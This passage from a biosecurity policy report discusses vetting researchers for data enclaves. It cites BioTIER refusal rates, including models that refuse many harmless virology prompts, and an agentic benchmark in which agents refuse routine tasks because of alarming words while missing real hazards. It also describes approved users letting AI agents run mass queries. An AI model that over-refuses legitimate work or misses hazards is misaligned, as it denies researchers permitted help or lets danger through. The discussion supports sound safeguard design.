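BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, gives an idea of where verified status would make a difference. It covers general-purpose language models rather than specialised biological ones. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, describe 542 prompts that 15 specialists with doctorates wrote by hand and sorted into three sets:

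- 249 prompts on the most dangerous subjects, such as evading the screening of DNA orders, which models should refuse to general users
- 149 on dual-use research, such as general methods of virus engineering, which models should refuse to the public but answer for verified researchers
- 144 on harmless biology, some of it close to the dangerous subjects, which models should answer for everyone

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* advises that models should refuse the first set of prompts for everyone except biosecurity specialists who have passed much deeper vetting. Those specialists would need access to test what a model can still do. This one test therefore calls for two kinds of credential. The prompts are also labelled by pathogen and subject, so a host could approve a researcher for one group of viruses and not others.

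SecureBio ran each prompt ten times on 52 models from ten developers. On the two restricted sets combined, refusal rates ranged from 5.6 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The strictest open-weight model, GPT-oss 120B, refused 47.1 per cent. Most models answered more than 98 per cent of the harmless prompts, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 per cent. Most errors by Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, the next most restrictive model, were on subjects close to the boundary, which a working virologist is likely to ask about.

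All these results treat the user as a member of the public. A model that served verified researchers perfectly would refuse the 249 most dangerous prompts and answer the 149 dual-use ones, for a refusal score of 62.6 per cent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, gives a model called Beam a score of 64.6 per cent under the policy for general users, the second highest of 13 models. The two scores are almost the same, but under that policy Beam's score means that it answered about a third of the prompts it should have refused. Nobody appears to have published results for the 149 prompts with and without proof of the user's status, the comparison that would be most useful to an enclave.

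Models' behaviour also changes quickly. When Marshall and colleagues repeated the test on four leading models in July 2026, a few weeks after the first run, Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate had risen from 45.5 to 73.5 per cent. GPT-5.5's had fallen from 67.2 to 52.3 per cent and Grok 4.20's from 80.2 to 68.0 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.8's had barely changed. A researcher could lose answers she relied on even if her own standing hadn't changed. If her credential were tied to a published policy, she would at least know what to expect.

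People with bad intentions may have little reason to apply for a credential when they can use a permissive model instead. DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 restricted prompts. Some of those answers may be useless, because the test records whether a model gives the substance of an answer but not whether the answer is right. But SecureBio estimates that openly available models are only about four months behind the best closed ones, so vetting is unlikely to protect general knowledge for long. Vetting makes more sense for an enclave's new measurements, which no public model has learned from.

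### Objections to vetting users

Checks on legitimacy can favour people at rich, established institutions, and sponsorship helps outsiders only if they know a willing sponsor. Accepting several kinds of evidence for the same fact would be fairer. A host that didn't recognise the Kenyan university could take a letter from the health ministry or phone a co-author elsewhere. This requires human reviewers, whose time costs money. An enclave could also publish its refusal rates by country so that others could see whether this flexibility was working.

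Insiders are harder to stop, because they can pass every check honestly. A scientist may form a harmful plan years after a host has vetted her, or may have hidden one from the start. Feldman and colleagues concede that no access system fully solves this. Monitoring can catch some insiders, as the Anthropic case suggests, but it will be less effective against someone whose approved project is close to her harmful plan, since her queries will look normal. An enclave can limit the damage by giving each user only what the project needs and capping how much she can take out.

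Vetting does not stop people from using stolen or borrowed accounts, as seems to have happened at UK Biobank. A credential is evidence that somebody passed a check, but the enclave still has to make sure that the same person is using the account. An enclave with foreign users could follow ONS in approving the places where people work, such as rooms at partner universities, including in Kenya, but probably only institutions with money and good connections would have such a room.

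AI agents raise a newer version of the same problem. A few of Carter and Butchello's interviewees thought hosting a tool and making basic checks on users would help keep bots away from it. These measures may stop a bot with no account, but an approved user can let an agent log in for her, and the agent can send far more queries than she could read. Carter and Butchello suggest extra verification for heavy users, which would catch some of these agents.

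The enclave can't rely on the agent to detect hazards either. *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise risks in biological research and refuse when they should. LatchBio's article on the same test, *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, reports that agents refuse based on the wording of a request rather than the biology. An agent may refuse a routine task that contains an alarming word, yet miss a hazard hidden in a protein structure file.

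An enclave should treat an AI agent as software and hold its user responsible for it, but holding the user responsible afterwards cannot undo the export of something dangerous. The enclave should also give each agent its own login and query limit, record its actions separately from its user's, and have a person approve anything that leaves. The agent would need to run inside the enclave, because one hosted by an outside company would send hazardous data to that company with every request.

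AI can also help people fake an application. Carter and Butchello would accept a website as evidence that an unfamiliar institution exists, but anyone can now produce a convincing one in an afternoon. FCDO lets ATAS applicants use AI to improve their wording, but refuses applications that contain false or unverifiable material. Enclaves could copy that rule, but it would work only if someone checked the claims against records the applicant doesn't control.

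### What a shared credential could certify

A shared credential would work best as a set of separate, dated facts, each with a named issuer. The digital passports that genomics databases use already have this form. The useful facts would be:

- the person's identity, and how the issuer checked it
- their current employer, confirmed recently by someone other than the applicant
- their research qualifications and field
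- any biosecurity training, with the date
- the result of a check against sanctions lists and criminal records

The UK Statistics Authority could supply part of the first and third today. An enclave could take accredited status into account without a change in the law, since Research Data Scotland already requires it for its own access service. Employers could supply the second, as they do for the NHS network, although the founder would need someone else to vouch for him. Biosecurity training would need an agreed course.

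A single label such as "verified researcher" would be simpler, but it wouldn't show why someone had earned it. The student might earn it for her statistics and the virologist for her knowledge of viruses. A host that saw only the label might give the student answers she couldn't handle safely, or wrongly assume that somebody had checked the virologist's criminal record.

Each enclave would still have to decide whether a project needs its data, which pathogens a user may work on, and whether the user may train a model or only query one. It would have to choose which issuers to trust, check export rules for users abroad, and monitor what users and their agents do. It would also need to find out promptly when an issuer withdraws something it has certified about a user, and then close that user's account.

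Only the background check has no obvious British issuer. ATAS covers only some foreigners at some institutions, and the police powers over laboratories apply to physical pathogens. For BDL-3 and BDL-4 data, the government could create a check like the American one, with published grounds for refusal, a right of appeal and one result that every enclave accepts. It should apply to British citizens as well as foreigners, and to company founders as well as academics. Very few people would probably fail it, most of them for reasons unrelated to biological weapons. The check would still be worth having as a minimum, provided that enclaves didn't take a clean record as proof of good intentions.
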